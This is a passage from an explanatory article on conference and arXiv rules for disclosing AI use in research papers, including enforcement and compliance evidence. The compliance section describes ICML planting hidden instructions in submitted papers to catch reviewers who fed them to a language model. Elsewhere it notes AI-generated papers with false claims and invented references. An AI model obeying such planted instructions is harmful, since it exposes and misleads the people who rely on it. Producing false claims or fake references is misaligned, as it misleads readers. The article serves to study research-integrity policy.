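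A limit of 20 papers is generous when each one costs $140. ICLR also requires anyone with three or more papers to review at least six, however many they submit. An established researcher could submit 20 papers alone, which would need about 60 reviews, and have to write only six. The one-paper limit is much stricter, but it applies to newcomers, not to companies whose staff have already published.

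A more promising measure would be to require a short video with each submission, in which an author explains the work, and to publish it under the author's name after review. Authors would then have to spend time on every paper they submit. An author could still read out an AI-written explanation, but would have a strong reason to understand it first because their name and face would be attached to the work. In the arithmetic study, an author preparing the video would have had to explain where the test expressions came from, and could have found the overlap before any reviewer saw the paper.

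## What have conferences decided since about disclosure, authorship and publication?

Authors can be made responsible for checking papers only if every paper has a human author. ICLR, which had hosted the 2025 experiment, made this a rule for 2026. Its programme chairs explained that if a language model produced an entire piece of research, "we still require a human author for accountability". Authors also had to disclose any use of a language model in the paper and on the submission form.

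The chairs based both rules on ICLR's existing Code of Ethics, which requires researchers to acknowledge all contributions and forbids false claims. If a model copies someone's text or invents a result, the human authors have broken the code and ICLR can reject their paper. Under these rules, Yamada and his co-authors could have submitted the arithmetic paper as AI-generated, but they would have been responsible for its false statement that the network had never seen the test expressions.

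Yanan Sui of Tsinghua University, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, described the rules differently, telling Scientific American that the main conference had "strict rules" against purely AI-written papers and that authors who used AI had to state clearly how. Sui may have meant papers with no human author, which would fit the written policy. If Sui meant any paper whose research and text came from AI, the written policy was more permissive than Sui suggested. The written policy is the more reliable source because the people who wrote it ran the main conference, while Sui was responsible for the workshops.

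### Enforcement at ICLR 2026

In November 2025, after complaints about AI-generated submissions and reviews, ICLR announced that it would reject papers with extensive undisclosed AI use without a full review. It used AI detectors only to pick out papers for a closer look. An area chair, a senior volunteer who oversees reviewing, then had to find concrete evidence, such as a false claim or an invented reference. ICLR later let authors appeal rejections based on references.

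This is fairer than rejecting papers on a detector's score alone, as the NeurIPS position track did for its highest-scoring papers. However, false claims and invented references are signs of carelessness. A careful team could have submitted an undisclosed AI-generated paper and probably gone undetected. Even the arithmetic paper might have escaped rejection, since its worst flaw was visible only in the code.

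Mohapatra and Pruthi (2026), in *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research*, examined 19,525 papers submitted to ICLR 2026 and found a statement about AI in 64% of them. Of these statements, 96.5% mentioned editing the text, 16.1% mentioned writing or editing code, and 2.1% mentioned generating synthetic data. We can't infer from the other 36% how many authors broke the disclosure rule, because some may not have used AI.

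Ninety-five papers included the same statement, word for word, denying that a language model had played any part in the ideas, methods or experimental design. Mohapatra and Pruthi first suspected that the papers shared authors, but the papers had none in common. Pangram, the detector that NeurIPS used for its position track, classified the statement as AI-generated.

### ICLR's lists for 2027

For 2027, every ICLR paper must include a section on AI use, which does not count towards the page limit. In ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for research and writing papers*, the organisers list twelve kinds of task for which authors must disclose AI use and sixteen for which they recommend it. Some examples:

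| Disclosure required | Disclosure recommended |
|---|---|
| Proposing or refining hypotheses | Brainstorming, finding research topics |
| Designing experiments | Suggesting experimental parameters |
| Implementing methods | Writing or editing software code |
| Generating synthetic data | Making figures |
| Interpreting results | Drafting parts of the paper |

To produce a paper, The AI Scientist-v2 does everything in the left-hand column, so its operators would have to disclose all of it. That comes close to the clear label that Yamada and his co-authors want. ICLR requires less disclosure when people do the research and AI writes it up, because authors may leave AI's drafting out of the statement.

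Some boundaries are also hard to apply. In machine learning, implementing a method mostly means writing code, so an author whose AI wrote the training program could put this under either heading. The ambiguity matters because the arithmetic study went wrong in its code.

ICLR's example statement matches a template by Mohapatra and Pruthi almost word for word, so one presumably comes from the other. Mohapatra and Pruthi based theirs on a survey of 109 computer science researchers, who rated from 1 to 5 how necessary disclosure was for various tasks. Proposing hypotheses averaged 3.54, and creating or editing code averaged 2.96. They suggested mandatory disclosure for the three tasks that scored at least 3.5, while ICLR requires it for four times as many.

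The lists cover what AI did, but not how much it did. "We used generative AI tools to propose hypotheses" could describe an afternoon with a chatbot or a system that ran for 15 hours without supervision. This difference mattered to the survey's respondents, whose ratings rose by about half a point when AI did most of the work under loose supervision. ICLR's example prompts authors to explain how they checked AI's work, which would often reveal who had been in charge, but it doesn't prompt them to say how many other manuscripts they generated and threw away.

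### Disclosure before review, and papers that stay public

The AI section is part of the submitted paper, so reviewers see it when they judge the research. Yamada and his co-authors had asked whether reviewers should judge the work on its merits before learning about any AI use, and ICLR has in effect decided against this. ICLR already required authors to disclose AI use in the paper's text in 2026, but the statement now has a fixed place and a standard form.

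Early disclosure can also hurt human authors. ICLR requires authors to disclose AI translation, and a reviewer who reads this disclosure may guess that they are not native English speakers. Mohapatra and Pruthi worry that this would reinforce existing biases, and they suggest hiding disclosures about language help during review. ICLR could do this by asking about translation only on the submission form, but for now authors have to mention it in the paper.

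ICLR's withdrawal rules would complicate a repeat of the 2025 experiment. Under the ICLR 2027 guidelines, a main-track paper withdrawn after the submission deadline stays on OpenReview in a public section for withdrawn papers and cannot be deleted. Its authors lose their anonymity immediately. Rejected papers also become public after the decisions. A team that wanted to test an AI-generated paper in the main track and then remove it completely would need an exception from ICLR.

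Such an exception might be of little use. A withdrawn paper on OpenReview has not passed peer review, and Yamada's team put its own manuscripts online anyway. The main difficulty is that a team that withdrew its paper before the reviews were in would immediately reveal who had written it.

ICLR is due to announce its 2027 decisions on 9 December 2026. Nobody yet knows whether reviewers treated papers with extensive AI disclosures more harshly. A simple comparison of scores won't be enough to tell, because those papers may also be worse.

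### Looser disclosure rules at NeurIPS and ICML

The other two leading machine learning conferences require less disclosure. In its main track, NeurIPS (2026) expected authors to describe language models and agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) only if they were an "important, original, or non-standard component of the approach". Authors did not have to mention editing help or basic coding assistance. The 2025 rule was nearly the same but did not mention agents.

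This rule works well for papers about language models but badly for papers written by them. In the arithmetic study, no language model was part of the method. The AI Scientist-v2 wrote all the code, which goes well beyond basic assistance, so a careful author would disclose at least that. But the rule covers AI used "in implementing the method", and an author could argue that this excludes inventing the hypothesis and writing the text. Readers might then never learn that the paper was AI-generated, which Yamada and his co-authors want labels to prevent.

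NeurIPS does not allow agents or language models to be listed as authors, because the human authors take responsibility for the work, including every figure and reference. NeurIPS can revoke a paper's publication, even after the conference, if its authors violate the ethics code.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) asked for even less disclosure. In its 2026 call for papers, ICML allowed AI to assist with both research and writing, and only encouraged authors to explain notable uses in their methodology. ICML also barred language models from authorship and held the human authors fully responsible for the content.

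Two sentences in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* nevertheless make a fully AI-generated paper hard to submit. The authors must have written the paper entirely themselves, and the author list must consist of exactly those individuals who contributed significantly to the research, so nobody qualifies as an author if a machine did all the work.

ICML probably did not write either sentence with such papers in mind. The first comes from a passage on citing other people's work, and taken literally it is hard to reconcile with the permission to use AI in writing. A team could also argue that choosing the idea and the best manuscript was a significant contribution. That argument might satisfy ICML but would weaken the team's claim that the system had done the science alone.

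According to Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, in *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, one submission of low-quality AI-generated content could lead ICML to reject every paper by any of the submission's authors, even authors who knew nothing about it. ICML went further than Yamada and his co-authors, who object to gaming peer review but propose no sanction. The threat should deter heads of large research groups, who have many papers to lose, but it would matter less to a company that submits a single paper for publicity.

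### A conference for AI authors

Agents4Science, an online conference held in October 2025, took the opposite approach to authorship. It required every paper to have an AI system as first author and allowed humans to be co-authors. The organisers, who included researchers from Stanford and the company Together AI, describe the results in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025).

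The conference received 315 submissions, of which 62 were incomplete. Three language models reviewed each of the remaining 253, and human experts read the 79 with the best average scores. The organisers accepted 48 papers. This process spared the experts from reading more than two thirds of the complete submissions, but it also meant that no expert read a paper to which the models gave low scores.

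Authors had to estimate AI's share of the work at four stages: forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results, and writing. At each stage they chose one of four bands, from at least 95% human to at least 95% AI. Unlike ICLR's lists, the bands indicate how much AI contributed. However, they depend on the authors' own estimates, and nobody can reliably measure whether AI contributed 94% or 96% of a hypothesis.

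Papers in the top AI band at all four stages made up 23.3% of submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. About seven of roughly 59 such submissions were accepted, a rate of about 12%, against 21% for the rest. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. They may be right, but if AI's share had made no difference, about eleven of these papers would have been accepted, and a shortfall of four could be chance. The gap almost disappears when the group includes every paper in which AI did at least half the work at every stage. Those papers made up 56.7% of submissions and 55.3% of acceptances.

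The organisers also searched the web for every reference, and only about 44% of the submissions had no suspicious ones. Disclosing AI's role had not made the authors careful, even at a conference where nobody had a reason to hide it.

Agents4Science was a separate venue for AI-generated papers and published every submission with its reviews and disclosure forms. Yamada and his co-authors had wanted the research community to agree on standards before such papers were published. Agents4Science did not wait for that agreement, but it published the papers under its own standard, and readers could hardly mistake them for ordinary human research.

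A shared standard is still some way off. The International Science Council (2026) has described plans for a global standard that would cover every kind of AI tool and every research task that might influence the results. For now, the plans cover only peer-reviewed articles.

### Preprints

Yamada and his co-authors want labels "in any public arena". The largest such arena for machine learning is arXiv, a website where researchers post papers without peer review. Authors there must report any significant use of generative AI and cannot list an AI tool as an author. Each author takes full responsibility for the whole paper. Volunteer moderators can reject work that lacks originality, and each author can post at most two new papers a month.

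None of this rules out an AI-generated paper that a person has checked, signed and disclosed. In May 2026, arXiv added a penalty for people who skip the checking. According to FlowingData (2026), authors may still use AI, but submitting "slop" leads to a one-year ban. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, announced the change on X. 404 Media quotes his list of faults, which includes plagiarism and incorrect references.

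arXiv's ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). Invented references can meet that standard, because anyone can look them up. An experiment with overlapping training and test data would be much harder to penalize, since a human could easily have made the same mistake. The research integrity experts in the article welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it at scale.

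### Compliance

Nearly all these rules depend on people reporting their own AI use honestly. The best evidence on whether researchers follow AI rules comes from an anonymous survey of reviewers by the organisers of ICML 2026. The conference had assigned each main-track reviewer to one of two policies. One banned language models entirely, and the other allowed them only for understanding papers and polishing the wording of reviews. According to *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026), 22.5% of those barred from using a language model reported using one anyway. Among reviewers under the looser policy, 36.5% reported at least one use that it prohibited.

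Authors may behave better, since admitting to AI use is easier than giving it up, or worse if they expect reviewers to hold the admission against them. Conferences also have less chance of catching authors than of catching reviewers. ICML put hidden instructions into submitted papers, which exposed reviewers who fed those papers to a language model. It rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 offenders, according to ICML's *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (2026). This method works because the organisers control the file that reviewers receive, but it cannot show who wrote a paper because authors make their own files.

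William Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, saw a disclosure rule fail while serving on the programme committee of SODA 2027, a leading conference on algorithms. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) reports that authors had to disclose AI use, but the rule was vague and violators were rarely disciplined. At least 12 of the 42 papers Kretschmer handled were poor and relied heavily on AI. Experts gave one of them good scores after reading its polished opening pages, without noticing that the later proofs had no substance.

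Another team admitted that it had never read its own SODA submission. A language model had generated the whole paper, and the team wanted to see whether it would get past human referees, whose comments it planned to use to train its system. Yamada and his co-authors had run the same kind of test a year earlier, with permission. Kretschmer still favours mandatory disclosure, but with much more detail than SODA required. That detail would help readers of honest papers, but it would not have stopped this team, which did not intend to be honest until after the reviews.

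### The rules compared

Every venue below except Agents4Science requires humans to take responsibility for the paper, but the rules on disclosure vary much more. The answers on publication apply to papers that are good enough to accept.

| Venue | Must authors disclose AI use? | When? | Can they publish a fully AI-generated paper? | Who answers for it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR 2026 | Yes, any use | On submission, in the paper and the form | Yes under the written policy, with a human author; Sui said no | The human authors |
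| ICLR 2027 | Yes for twelve kinds of task; recommended for sixteen more | On submission, in the paper; partly in the form | No explicit ban | The authors |
| NeurIPS 2026, main track | Only if AI is an important, original or non-standard part of the method | On submission, in the paper | No explicit ban, but AI cannot be an author | The human authors |
| ICML 2026 | No, only encouraged | No set time | Doubtful, because the authors must have written the paper themselves | The human authors, who risk all their submissions |
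| Agents4Science 2025 | Yes, with AI's share at four stages | On submission, in a checklist | Yes, and about seven of the 48 accepted papers were | In practice, the human co-authors |
| arXiv | Yes, if the use is significant | On posting, in the paper | No explicit ban, but moderators can decline it | Everyone who signs it |
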